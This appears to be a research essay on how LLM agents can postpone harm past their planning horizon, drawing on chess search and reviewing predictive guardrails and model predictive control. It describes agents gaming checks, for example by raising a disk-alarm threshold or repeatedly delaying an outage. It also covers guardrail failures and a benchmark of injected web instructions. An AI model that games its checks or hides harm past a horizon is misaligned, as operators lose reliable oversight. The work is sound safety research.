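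*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) offers some evidence on how to divide the work between programs and models. In its simulated projects, a program blocked actions that conflicted with a record of the task. This helped when failures were frequent and could be identified from the record alone. It could do harm when the right action depended on judgment beyond what the record contained, and it blocked correct actions when the record was wrong. This suggests that a program should enforce the checks in the table's middle column and a model should handle the questions in the last column.

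Many agents will never reach a state that meets all five conditions. In chess, captures run out within a few moves, but a busy server always has work under way, and an agent may wait a month for a reply. An agent therefore needs a limit on how far it follows unresolved matters, and some way to show that it stopped early.

Beal's method for searches cut short would suit this. It returns a best guess and a range that contains the true score. Suppose the agent can ask a colleague for a larger disk, at a cost of 1. If the colleague agrees in time, the plan scores −1, and if not, the disk fills and the plan scores −11. Migrating scores −4, which falls within the range from −11 to −1, so the agent can see that the better choice depends on the reply, which it could not see from a single score of −1.

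### Simulating an agent that does nothing

A more direct test can be based on the null move. In chess, passing leaves the material unchanged, so the floor requires no simulation. A server changes even when the agent does nothing, so scoring it when the plan ends would repeat the original error. The agent should instead simulate taking no further action after the plan ends and add the result to the plan's score.

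In the server example, the disk fills at the third step unless the agent intervenes, and each deletion delays this by one step. The table shows the scores of three-step plans when the agent simulates three more steps of doing nothing.

| Plan | Score within the plan | Score while doing nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Delete files once | −1 | −10 | −11 |
| Delete files twice | −2 | −10 | −12 |
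| Delete files three times | −3 | −10 | −13 |
| Migrate the data | −4 | 0 | −4 |

Without the test, the agent preferred a single deletion at −1. With it, that plan scores −11 and the agent migrates.

The simulation should last at least as long as the longest delay the plan can achieve. One extra step would reveal the full disk after a single deletion, but the agent could then delete files twice, delay the failure to step five and score −2. With two extra steps, it could delete files three times and score −3. With three extra steps, every postponement fails. In the slower version of the example, where each deletion gains a week, three deletions in three days would gain 21 days, so the agent would have to simulate three weeks of inaction.

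This is still much less work than planning further ahead. With three possible actions at every step, a full search to depth six simulates 1,092 steps. A search to depth three simulates 39, and adding three steps of inaction at each of its 27 leaves brings the total to 120.

An agent also avoids the problem of zugzwang, provided it can stop acting. Doing nothing is then one of its options, so if the simulation is accurate, the best continuation is worth at least as much as the simulated value of doing nothing, but it may be worth far more. If a plan ends halfway through the migration, with the service offline, simulating inaction leaves the service offline and makes a good plan look terrible.

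Quiescence search remedies this by also trying the moves that could improve on the floor. From each leaf, the agent would simulate both doing nothing and finishing whatever is open, and keep the better score. In the server example, postponement would still lose if a later migration counted as finishing, because one deletion followed by a migration scores −5, while migrating at once scores −4.

### Inaction tests in earlier research

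Researchers in reinforcement learning have used similar simulations to discourage agents from causing side effects. They compare what happens after an action with what would have happened without it. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), an agent drops a vase from a building. The vase is intact immediately afterwards, so comparing the two states then could miss the damage. If both simulations then continue with the agent doing nothing, the vase breaks only in the one where the agent dropped it. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) likewise found that comparing over a single step penalises delayed effects too little, and proposed longer simulations.

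*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a version that runs both simulations indefinitely and compares them at every step, but it discounts later steps, so it can still neglect a slow outage. If the simulation has a fixed length, the designer has to make it long enough to include the delayed effects, as *Low impact agency* (2023) points out.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) objects, as in the case of the half-finished migration, that an agent that jumps cannot prepare its landing if the simulation allows no further actions. The paper suggests simulating the agent's current policy instead, but the server agent's policy is to keep deleting files. The simulation would then contain more deletions instead of a full disk, and only the accumulated harm from those deletions could count against postponement.

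These methods measure how much an agent disturbs its surroundings. The test proposed here instead uses the simulation to score the end of a plan more accurately.

### What the test would miss

Some harm appears only when the agent acts again. Suppose one of the files it deletes is the only backup of the database. Nothing goes wrong while the agent does nothing, but if a later migration fails, the data are lost. To foresee this loss, the agent would have to simulate the migration and its possible failure.

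Other people can trigger harm too. A colleague may need one of the deleted files for a report next month. An accurate simulation of the server will include the error if an automatic job produces the report, but if the colleague starts it by hand, the simulation must also predict what the colleague will do. Simulating the agent doing nothing should therefore mean that the agent stops while everyone else carries on, which is much harder to simulate than a growing database.

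The test also inherits every error in the world model, such as leaving out the database's growth. Running it on a copy of the server with simulated traffic would avoid some of these errors, but *Planarian* stresses that such copies must cover remote state as well as local files. Experimenting on a copied server would be dangerous if it still used the real payment service.

### Agent systems with similar checks

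Several agent systems already contain parts of this method. *Mind-Studio* (2026) has a model choose moves in video games from a table of outcomes several steps ahead. The system counts a subgoal as reached only when a program confirms it in the real game, not when it is merely predicted. If the agent makes no progress for a set number of steps, the system returns to the last confirmed checkpoint. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling agent errors, lists "stopping too early" as a type of failure and recommends checking completion against the state of the whole task.

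These checks cover the state an agent has reached, whereas quiescence search would apply them to the imagined states at the end of a plan. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language-agent planner that searches imagined states, but only to a fixed depth, so it may stop while something important is still happening.

The five conditions and the do-nothing test for leaves are therefore a proposal derived from chess, and the server calculation shows only that they work when the simulation is accurate. A fair trial would run the same agent with and without the test. Some tasks should let it postpone a failure easily, and others should require a bad intermediate state, such as taking a service offline briefly. The test would be useful if it reduced postponement in the first group without making the agent avoid necessary work in the second.

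## Extensions: searching some lines deeper than others

Quiescence search follows only forcing moves at the leaves. An *extension* searches selected lines deeper and considers ordinary moves there too. Berliner illustrated the need for extensions with a combination that a former world champion played while facing 20 opponents at once. White sacrifices the queen and forces checkmate nine moves later, 19 plies in all.

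A program that considers ten moves in every position reaches 100,000 leaves at five plies and 10¹⁹ at nineteen. But Black has few choices in this line, so a program with a rule for selecting it could search it to the end.

### Checking a new best line

Whenever Greenblatt's program found a new best line, it searched that line two plies further to see whether the advantage lasted. This adds little work because the best line seldom changes. For an agent with three possible actions at every step, a full search simulates 39 steps to reach depth three and 363 to reach depth five. Extending a single line from depth three to depth five adds only 12 steps to the 39.

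Searching two plies deeper works in Berliner's position with the trapped bishop. The program then sees Black's push to c4 and finds that giving up the e-pawn would lose the pawn as well as the bishop. To postpone the bishop's loss beyond the longer search, it would need a second delay, and the two delays together would lose as much material as the bishop is worth.

Berliner objected that the check finds only threats that take one move to carry out. He thought programmers seldom noticed this because their programs were still too weak for two-move threats to be a major cause of trouble. In his view, "merely shifting the horizon" could not solve the problem.

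The server example supports him. A two-step extension lengthens the three-step plan to five steps, but three deletions still carry a lower penalty than migrating (3 compared with 4), so the agent keeps deleting files. It migrates only with a four-step extension, or a 28-day extension in the slower version, where each deletion gains a week. The do-nothing test needed only three extra steps because the agent could not delete more files during them.

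### Extending forced moves

In chess, a check is often an easy way to delay a loss, because the opponent has to answer it immediately. Marsland describes programs that search a line one ply deeper for each check in it. A check and its reply take up two plies, so this restores half the depth the delay used. Programs also extend recaptures, because a player who has just lost a piece usually has to take one back. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Extensions* gives one ply as the typical extra depth.

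A similar rule, adding one step to a plan for each deletion it contains, would solve the server problem. A plan with one deletion would cover four steps, and the disk would fill at the fourth. A plan with two deletions would cover five steps, and the disk would fill at the fifth. The outage would stay inside the plan however many files the agent deleted, so the penalty for postponing would always be more than 10 and the agent would migrate at once.

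This works where the two-step extension failed because the extra depth grows with the delay. But the designer has to know which actions cause delay, and each of those actions must extend the search by as many steps as it delays the harm. The search also needs a limit, or it would never stop when the supply of temporary files is endless.

Lines of different lengths are harder to compare. *Research Re* warns that scores become less consistent as a search becomes more selective, and that a good move may not be searched deeply enough if it looks poor at first. Costs that build up over time also make longer plans look worse. If running the server costs 1 per day, a six-day plan costs 3 more than a three-day plan even when nothing else differs. The agent could correct for this by simulating the shorter plan for three more days with no further action.

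### Singular extensions

Checks and recaptures are easy to recognise, but many forced moves are neither. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) introduced an extension that needs no knowledge of chess and applies to a *singular* move, one that is much better than every alternative.

To find such moves, a program searches the alternatives to a reduced depth and checks whether any comes within a set margin of the best move, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* explains. Suppose the best move keeps the game level and the margin is half a pawn. If every alternative leaves the player more than half a pawn behind, the best move is singular, and the program searches it again with extra depth. Searching the alternatives adds the most computation.

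The rule can expose many delays, because a delaying move works by forcing a reply. When White gives up a rook for a bishop in Berliner's position, Black's recapture is probably far better than any other reply, so the program would search further after the recapture and might reach the push to c4.

On the server, the same rule would stop the search too soon. Suppose the agent searches one step deeper whenever its best plan leads the alternatives by at least 2. At depth three, postponing has a penalty of 1 and migrating has a penalty of 4, so the agent extends the search. At depth four, the penalty for postponing rises to 2, which still leaves a lead of 2, so the agent extends again. At depth five, the penalty is 3 and the lead is only 1, so the agent stops and deletes files, although searching two steps deeper would have reversed its choice.

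Reports differ on how much singular extensions help in chess. Anantharaman and colleagues credited them, more than speed, for their program ChipTest's victory in the 1987 North American computer championship. Its successor, Deep Thought, solved 297 of 299 tactical puzzles with them. But in a 1998 forum discussion, one participant cited a later report by Anantharaman that the extensions gave no net benefit, because detecting singular moves took as much work as the extensions saved. Hyatt (1998), a chess programmer, replied that this finding came only from tactical test positions.

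Results from Beal and Smith (1995) may explain some of the disagreement. They tested several extension rules, alone and in combination, on a fixed set of positions and counted how many positions the program had to examine. Singular extensions greatly helped a fixed-depth search but hurt one that already used check extensions, recaptures and null moves. Those rules probably extended many of the same lines, so singular extensions mostly added work.

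Later experience with complete games supports this. In *ELO value of TTSE?*, a programmer who posts as bob reports that he tried the full method and found no gain in playing strength, though he tested it mostly in fast games. He adds that Hsu and Campbell told him their first estimate of the gain had been much too high.

Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also relied on extensions. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list a strong emphasis on extensions among the reasons for the machine's success, along with special chips, parallel processing and a complex evaluation function. We can't tell from the match how much each contributed.

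### Recording each threat

Berliner suggested another remedy that does not require guessing how much depth is enough. The program would keep a description of every bad effect it found during the search, and the leaf search would check each one. In the bishop position, examining the immediate retreat would show that the push to c4 wins the bishop. After the pawn sacrifice, the program would try the same push at the leaf, even though it is not a capture, and find that the threat remains.

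He offered this only as a possibility and did not build it into CAPS-II. That program did have a related mechanism called the Causality Facility, which described what had gone wrong in part of the tree and used the description to narrow the search for a remedy. An agent with a similar mechanism would look for ways to get more storage as soon as it predicted a full disk, so it would be more likely to propose migrating.

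For a language agent, an entry in such a record might contain the following.

| Part of the entry | Example for the server |
|---|---|
| Harm and cost | The disk fills and the service stops, at a cost of 10 |
| Cause | The database keeps growing |
| Expected time | Step three |
| What would remove the harm | Enough space for as long as the server stays in use, or an end to the growth |
| Check at each leaf | Free space, daily growth and the planned end of service |
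| History | One deletion moved the expected time to step four |

At every leaf, a program would use the entry to decide whether the plan had removed the harm or only postponed it. If the harm was only postponed, the program would add the cost of 10 to the plan. One deletion would then cost 11 and three would cost 13, while migrating would still cost 4. The agent would migrate at depth three, even if each deletion gained a week, because the entry includes the growth of the database. The estimate of the harm could be rough, since any added cost above 3 would change the decision.

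The agent can record the harm only after finding it, so the record stays empty if its world model leaves out the growth of the database. A short search is less of a problem as long as it reaches the harm while the agent can still prevent it. At depth two, for example, the agent would miss the full disk at first but find it one step later, when it could still migrate.

The wording of the entry matters too, and recording the cause as well as the event helps with three problems. If the entry records only that the disk will fill on Wednesday, a deletion that moves the outage to Thursday appears to remove the harm. If the entry is just "storage problems", the agent may keep adding a penalty after a successful migration. An entry about one particular disk would not cover a plan that moves the files to another disk, which then fills instead.

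The check can also fail. If it relies on the disk alarm, the agent can pass by raising the alarm's threshold, so the check should measure free space directly. If the language model that made the plan also decides whether the harm is gone, it may repeat its own overoptimistic mistake. A false entry causes the opposite error, because an imagined harm would count against every plan until somebody deletes the entry.

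Delay is sometimes the right choice, such as when a larger disk will arrive next week. The record should therefore let a plan count a harm as removed if the agent has evidence that a later event will remove it. An agent that replans at every step also has to keep the record from one plan to the next. The record would then show that the agent had already postponed the same outage five times, which can't be seen from any single plan.

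### Letting the search choose its own depth

Monte Carlo tree search extends promising lines without a separate rule. Nguyen and Ramanujan describe the most common version, which starts each simulation from the present state and repeatedly picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average score of earlier simulations that took the action, n is the number of those simulations, N is the number of visits to the current state, and c controls how much the search favours actions it has tried less often.

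Suppose c is 0.5 and the search has visited a state 100 times. Action A has an average of 0.8 and action B has 0.5. If the search has tried A 95 times and B five times, the formula gives A 0.91 and B 0.98, so the search tries B. If it has tried A 80 times and B 20 times, the values are 0.92 and 0.74, so it tries A.

Each simulation continues until it reaches a state outside the tree. The search scores this state, adds it to the tree and updates the averages along the path. Lines with good scores therefore get more visits and grow deeper.

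This helps against postponement. A line that looks good only because its loss is delayed gets more simulations until some of them reach the loss. But the earlier scores remain in the average. If 90 simulations score a line 1 and the next ten reach the loss and score it 0, the average is still 0.9. Given unlimited simulations, the method finds the best action, but Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a proof that in the worst case the time needed grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

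Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman argued in 2010 that the method is particularly prone to misjudging *shallow traps*, positions in which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. Suppose a move allows 30 replies, of which one wins for the opponent and the others are good for the player. After one simulation of each reply, the move's average score is 97 percent. The search needs many more simulations before the winning reply dominates the average, whereas an ordinary tree search would score the move by that reply as soon as it had examined all 30.

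This weakness matters for an agent with an adversary, such as one that defends a network against an attacker. It matters less on the server, because if one outcome in 30 is bad purely by chance, the average gives it the right weight.

### Two agent planners with a fixed depth

Wang and colleagues' planner, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search but looks at most three steps ahead by default.

1. Starting from the current state, FLARE follows the formula above, in a slightly modified form, down its search tree. At a state it has not expanded before, a language model proposes a small set of actions, and the simulation stops.
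2. FLARE looks for a similar path that it has already scored. If the two are similar enough, it reuses the old score. Otherwise a language model scores the new path by comparing it with other sampled paths.
3. FLARE uses this score to update the value of every action on the path.
4. After a set number of simulations, the agent takes the first action with the highest value and plans again from the new state.

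Wang and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions about knowledge graphs, with four language models and two agent frameworks. The table shows the average percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Planning method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

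Limiting the proposed actions saved a lot of computation. In one comparison, FLARE answered 74.9 percent of questions correctly with about 21,000 tokens. It needed 61,000 tokens to do about as well without the limit, and 34,000 to reach 74.6 percent without the memory of earlier scores. Replanning may also have helped, since a tree search that committed to its whole plan completed 73.5 percent of the household tasks, about four points less than FLARE.

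FLARE gives some lines more simulations than others, but no simulation can go beyond the depth limit. If that limit is three steps, the search misses a disk that fills up at step four unless the language model infers it from the first three. Reusing scores could make the problem even harder to detect, because FLARE may give the same score to two paths with almost the same description when only one ends with a database that is still growing.

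The planner in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* also stops at a fixed depth, for example three steps with four actions at each. A language model proposes the actions, predicts the next state and reward, and estimates the value of the last state. An action's value is its predicted reward, minus a small penalty for taking a step, plus the discounted value of what follows.

After every episode, the model writes short facts that would have improved its predictions, such as the location of a hole in a frozen lake. To test a new fact, the agent replays the episode and keeps the fact only if it makes the model's next-step predictions more accurate. It discards any fact that the next episode contradicts.

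On a small frozen lake with many holes, this planner earned an average total reward of 31.8, compared with 20.2 for an agent that used facts without search and −265.2 for one with neither. In a crafting game, the planner and the facts-only agent scored almost the same, at 150.3 and 149.7. On three household tasks, the planner scored between 19.5 and 22.9, and the facts-only agent scored between 4.7 and 15.5. The uncertainty is large in most of these comparisons. In further tests, lookahead without learned facts could reduce performance.

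Like Berliner's record, the stored facts let the planner account for a danger without rediscovering it. But Berliner's program would record a loss found in its search, while this agent learns from what has already happened, so it might learn about the full disk only after an outage. The test of new facts could also reject a slow trend, because one more day of growth barely changes the next observation.

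At depth three, the planner simulates up to 84 steps for each decision, and at depth five it would simulate up to 1,364. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* proposes adjusting the depth to the difficulty of the task or the agent's uncertainty, but leaves this to future work.

### What could trigger an extension in an agent

An agent could look further ahead before any action that it cannot undo. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a single early choice accounts for much of the difference between planning rules. On the server, however, the rule might apply to the migration, which is a large change, but not to the deletion of worthless temporary files. It would work better if it applied whenever the agent is about to lose an option. The agent can migrate only during the first five steps, so under this rule it would search deeper at the fifth step, before the chance passes.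 If it searched four steps deeper, it would migrate then, after four deletions, for a total cost of 8 instead of 18.

Disagreement between judges is easy to measure in systems that already collect several ratings of each state. It could reveal that a page is ambiguous or that a prediction is doubtful. But if all the judges leave out the database's growth, they will agree that the server is healthy after a deletion. Disagreement would be more useful if only one of two judges had the disk-use forecast, because a difference between their ratings would then point to the missing information.

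A sudden rise in score is close to Greenblatt's trigger and fits postponement best. In the three-step plan, doing nothing carries a penalty of 10, and one deletion reduces it to 1. Such a large improvement from one small action is a reason to search further. Migrating also reduces the penalty sharply, to 4, so the agent would extend both plans. When the search goes from three steps to five, the penalty for postponing rises from 1 to 3, while the penalty for migrating stays at 4.

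The agent would still prefer deletion if it looked only at the final scores, but the penalty for postponing grows by 1 with every step of delay. An agent that takes this trend into account could migrate without searching to depth seven. In the slower version, the penalty grows only once a week, so a two-day extension would show no change. The extension has to be at least as long as the interval between delaying actions.

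Neither FLARE nor the fact-augmented planner tests any of these triggers. The experiment by Qian and colleagues comes closer, because it let models decide when to consult a one-step simulator. Most models did worse with the simulator, which is a reason to have a program apply the trigger instead of leaving it to the model. However, the experiment did not test deeper search.

A fair test of extensions would give two agents the same number of simulated steps. One would use some of them on extensions, while the other would search every line to the same depth. Beal and Smith's results suggest also testing each trigger alongside other safeguards, since the do-nothing test might already catch most of the same delays.

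## Predicting delayed harm before acting, and ending plans in safe states

Quiescence search and extensions change how a planner searches. A *guardrail* sits outside the planner, where it inspects each action the agent proposes and can stop it. Most guardrails are reactive, judging an action only by what they can observe when the agent proposes it. A *predictive guardrail* uses a world model to forecast the action's consequences, and a gate then admits the action or returns it to the agent for revision.

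### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a software project running and tried to change the computer's main version of Python. The change solves the immediate problem, so a reactive guardrail would probably allow it. But it could break the package manager and other important services that depend on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the whole system.

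Their guardrail starts with a list of policies that a language model has extracted from written safety rules. It then handles each proposed action as follows:

1. A language model, acting as the world model, predicts how the screen will change. It also describes the longer-term effect, such as whether the action creates an obstacle that nobody can remove.
2. The same model lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
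3. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the agent carries out the action.
4. Otherwise the model explains the problem, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a maximum number of attempts.

SafePred produces the longer-term description without a rollout, because Chen and colleagues consider multi-step simulations unreliable. In search terms, it looks one step ahead and leaves everything later to the leaf evaluation.

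With GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model, the guardrail raised policy compliance on OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, to 99 percent of tasks, from 87 percent without a guardrail. On WASP, which tests whether instructions planted in web pages can mislead an agent, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 percent. Task success also rose, from 22 to 35 percent on OS-Harm and from 63.1 to 97.6 percent on WASP. On OS-Harm, the guardrail nearly doubled the number of tokens per task and tripled the time.

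Little of this improvement concerns delayed harm. Chen and colleagues identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent complied in 41 of them without a guardrail, and SafePred prevented the other three violations. They report a 35.0 percent success rate on these tasks, but that is the figure for the whole benchmark, and no whole number of successes out of 44 gives it. Their other percentages imply 11 successes, compared with 10 without a guardrail. They acknowledge that current benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

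SafePred-8B, a smaller guardrail trained on about 1,400 predictions by larger models, reached 94 percent compliance on OS-Harm. The larger models had made those predictions on OS-Harm too, so the score is weak evidence of how well SafePred-8B would do elsewhere.

### JANUS

*Janus* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates delayed harm with a conflict between two tasks. An agent has set up a computer to calculate lighting for a video game on its graphics card, using version R580 of the card's driver. Later, the agent has to train a machine-learning model and plans to install version R590. The new driver suits the second task but disables a component that the lighting software needs. To predict this conflict, a guardrail has to connect the update to the lighting setup the agent finished earlier.

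JANUS trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make such connections. Xiong and colleagues had language models play out agent tasks with simulated tools, and then the researchers cut the runs at important decision points. GPT-5.5 labelled the part before each cut as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and summarised what happened afterwards. This produced 75,180 training examples.

The model learns to write a short forecast from the first part of a run, and then to judge safety from that part and the forecast together. Each forecast earns

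0.5 × similarity to what happened + 0.5 × usefulness to the judge

where usefulness is the average reward of eight judgments based on the forecast. Suppose one forecast matches the rest of the run closely, with a similarity of 0.9, but leaves out the driver conflict, so only two of the eight judgments are right. Another has a similarity of 0.6 but mentions the conflict, and all eight judgments are right. Ignoring a small reward for correct formatting, the first earns 0.58 and the second 0.80. The training therefore discourages the kind of omission that would hide the growth of the server's database.

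Xiong and colleagues call their trained guardrail VANGUARD. With it, harmful outcomes occurred in an average of 7.1 percent of test cases on four safety benchmarks, compared with 39.7 percent without a guardrail and 23.0 percent with six other defences. On the one benchmark that also had harmless tasks, the agent completed as many of them with VANGUARD as without a guardrail. When they trained the model without forecasting, the average rate of harmful outcomes on three benchmarks rose from 7.2 to 14.9 percent.

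The protection was much weaker early in a run. When VANGUARD was given only the first quarter of each run, the average rate on those three benchmarks was 28.0 percent. On LPS-Bench, which tests long-horizon planning and so is the most relevant here, it was 49.8 percent, compared with 7.5 percent with the full run. A late warning is enough for the driver update, because the agent can still decide not to install it, but on the server the chance to migrate may have passed by then. The training labels also cover only harm within the simulated run, so the model isn't trained on outages that come after the task has ended.

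### Testing whether the forecasts help

An improvement in safety does not show that the forecasts caused it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no world model, agents that could choose to consult one, and agents with a gate that checked their actions and blocked those it rated too risky. The forecasts followed SafePred's method, and by default the same model served as agent and world model.

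The experiments used one benchmark of digital office work and one of household tasks in a simulator. The table compares the agent's results without forecasts to its results with the gate. The first two columns are scores out of 100, and the last is the percentage of household tasks the agent finished with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Safety adherence, digital | Task completion, digital | Safe success, household |
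|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The gate made all four agents follow the safety rules more closely on digital tasks, though two of them completed noticeably less. On household tasks, only Gemini clearly became safer. The gate also multiplied token use by 6.3 on digital tasks and by 3.2 on household tasks.

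When forecasts were optional, safety adherence rose slightly for two agents and fell for the other two. The agents consulted the world model in 25 to 47 percent of digital tasks and at most 16 percent of household tasks, much as Qian and colleagues' agents often ignored their simulator. After consulting the world model in digital tasks, the four agents usually changed their next action, but seldom from an unsafe one to a safe one.

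Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts on recorded runs. Seven models predicted whether the current action and those that followed it were risky, up to the sixth action in digital work and the third in the household. *Recall*, the share of risky actions that a model flags, often fell after the first action. Accuracy could stay high even when recall fell, because most actions are harmless. If ten of 100 actions are risky and a model flags two of the ten and nothing else, its accuracy is 92 percent but its recall is 20 percent.

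This test differs from predicting delayed harm. The label at the fourth step shows whether the fourth recorded action was risky, and that action may have nothing to do with the first. To predict that label, a model has to guess what the agent will do next. Deletions on the server could each be labeled harmless, since the outage is an event, not an action by the agent.

### What the inverted forecasts show

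Zhao and colleagues altered the content of the forecasts to test whether agents used it. In one condition they reversed every forecast, so the gate blocked actions that the world model predicted to be safe and allowed those it predicted to be risky. Qwen3.5-27B then scored 90.1 on safety adherence, up from 85.1 with the original forecasts, but its task completion fell to 13.7. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 on safety and 4.7 on completion.

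This is probably because most proposed actions look harmless, so the reversed gate stopped most of the work, and an agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule. A high safety score therefore doesn't prove that a guardrail predicted harm, and it means little unless the agent also completes its tasks. The result doesn't make the original forecasts worthless, because Qwen still completed 82.4 percent of the work with them. A gate that blocks the same number of actions at random would be a useful additional control.

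Another condition kept the gate's original verdicts but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety adherence rose to 88.6 and its completion fell to 71.9. The verdicts alone were enough to keep Qwen within the rules, and the explanations mainly helped it find another way to finish. Gemini did worse on both measures without the real explanations.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecasts with real outcomes by running each proposed action in a copy of the environment before it was taken. Safety adherence stayed about the same for Qwen and GLM but rose from 72.2 to 82.4 for Gemini. Each test covered a single action, so it could not show what that action would lead to several steps later.

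One household run shows what can happen when a guardrail blocks an action and the agent has no safe alternative. The agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked this and returned an instruction to switch off the strip first, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The guardrail allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

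The driver update would cause the failure that JANUS is meant to prevent, so blocking the update prevents it. On the server, however, each deletion delays the outage instead of causing it, so a guardrail that predicts the harm a deletion will do can correctly predict none every time. A better forecast of the next action's effects would not change this. The guardrail would have to assess what options the agent will have left when its plan ends.

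### Plans that end in a safe state

Control engineers have a method for this. In model predictive control, their name for receding-horizon planning, the controller minimises

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + F(xₙ)

Here x₀ to xₙ are the states, u₀ to uₙ₋₁ are the actions, ℓ is the cost of one step, and F is the leaf evaluation, expressed as a cost. The engineer can require the last state, xₙ, to lie in a chosen set of states, called the *terminal set*. The controller then rejects any plan that ends elsewhere, however low its cost. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, credits the now standard theory of this method to Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*.

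The terminal set must have a property that Grüne calls *viability*, which means that from every state in the set, at least one permitted action keeps the system in the set. A system that enters the set can therefore stay in it indefinitely.

Viability guarantees *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the planner can find an acceptable plan now, it can find one at every later step. Suppose it has a three-step plan that ends in the terminal set, and it carries out the first action. The two remaining actions still lead into the set, and because the set is viable, the planner can add a third action that stays there, which makes a new acceptable three-step plan. It may find a better plan, but it can always use this one, and the same argument applies at the next step.

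A short horizon is then enough for safety because the planner only has to reach a state from which somebody has already worked out how to avoid the harm. How short the horizon can be depends on the size of the terminal set. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains that if the set contains every state from which the system can stay within its limits, a longer horizon adds no starting states with an acceptable plan. If the set contains only one resting state, a longer horizon does add some.

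In the server example, the smallest sensible terminal set contains only states in which the agent has already migrated the data. If migration took four steps, an agent that plans three steps ahead would have no acceptable plan, because it could not finish migrating in three steps. A larger set would also include states in which the agent still has time to migrate, and planning three steps ahead would then be enough.

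### The server with a terminal set

As before, the disk fills in three steps, a deletion costs 1 and delays this by one step, and a one-step migration costs 4 but is possible only in the first five steps. At depth three, the agent's total cost was 18.

Now suppose every plan must end either with the data migrated or with the disk still working and migration possible at the next step. These end states form a viable set. If the agent has not yet migrated the data, it can do so at the next step, and after that it can stay in the set by doing nothing. The set of all states in which the disk is not yet full is not viable, because in some of them the disk is about to fill and the agent has no remedy left.

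At step one, the agent plans one deletion. The plan is acceptable because it ends after step three, when the agent could still migrate at step four, so the agent deletes files. At step two, a plan with one more deletion ends after step four, with one chance to migrate left, so the agent deletes files again. At step three, every plan ends after step five, when migration is no longer possible. Only plans that include a migration are acceptable, so the agent migrates. The total is 6 instead of 18.

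| Planning depth | Total without a terminal set | Actions with a terminal set | Total with a terminal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | wait, wait, delete, delete, migrate | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | wait, delete, delete, migrate | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | delete, delete, migrate | 6 |
| 4 | 17 | delete, migrate | 5 |
| 5 | 16 | migrate | 4 |

With a terminal set, even an agent that looks only one step ahead avoids the outage, whereas an agent without one had to look seven steps ahead before it preferred to migrate at the start.

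The agent still wastes up to two deletions, because the terminal set only guarantees that it can avoid the outage. For the agent to act efficiently too, the leaf evaluation F must include the cost of the remedy. Suppose F is 4 before the agent migrates and 0 afterwards. At depth three, deleting now and migrating later costs 5, while migrating now costs 4, so the agent migrates immediately. Grüne's general condition is that in every state of the terminal set, some action must keep the system in the set and reduce F by at least the cost of that action. The agent's actual total cost then never exceeds the cost of its first plan. With F at zero, the server does not meet this condition, and the first plan's predicted cost was 1 while the actual total was 6.

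The do-nothing test from the discussion of quiescence search is a special case, in which the only permitted way to stay safe is to stop acting.

### A guardrail with a fallback

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply this idea to guardrails for language agents. They argue that most guardrails respond to danger by refusing to act, which can itself cause harm. For example, a car heading towards an obstacle will crash if the agent driving it refuses to steer.

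They define a *margin*, which is positive in acceptable states and negative after a failure. For a shopping assistant, it could be the user's bank balance minus their monthly living costs. The value of a state is the lowest margin the agent will ever reach if it does its best to avoid failure. States with a value of zero or more form the *safe set*, which contains every state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Their guardrail allows an action if the agent can still avoid failure afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes an action from a *fallback policy*, a second policy trained only to stay safe.

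Nobody can calculate this value exactly for an agent that reads and writes text, so Pandya and colleagues estimate it with reinforcement learning. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, their guardrail detected danger more reliably than guardrails trained on text labels, without lowering task performance.

To make the training converge, they discount the future, which can bring back a planning horizon. Suppose failure is certain, and the margin is 1 in every state before it and −1 from then on. If n acceptable states come before the failure, their training equation gives the current action a value of

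1 − 2γⁿ

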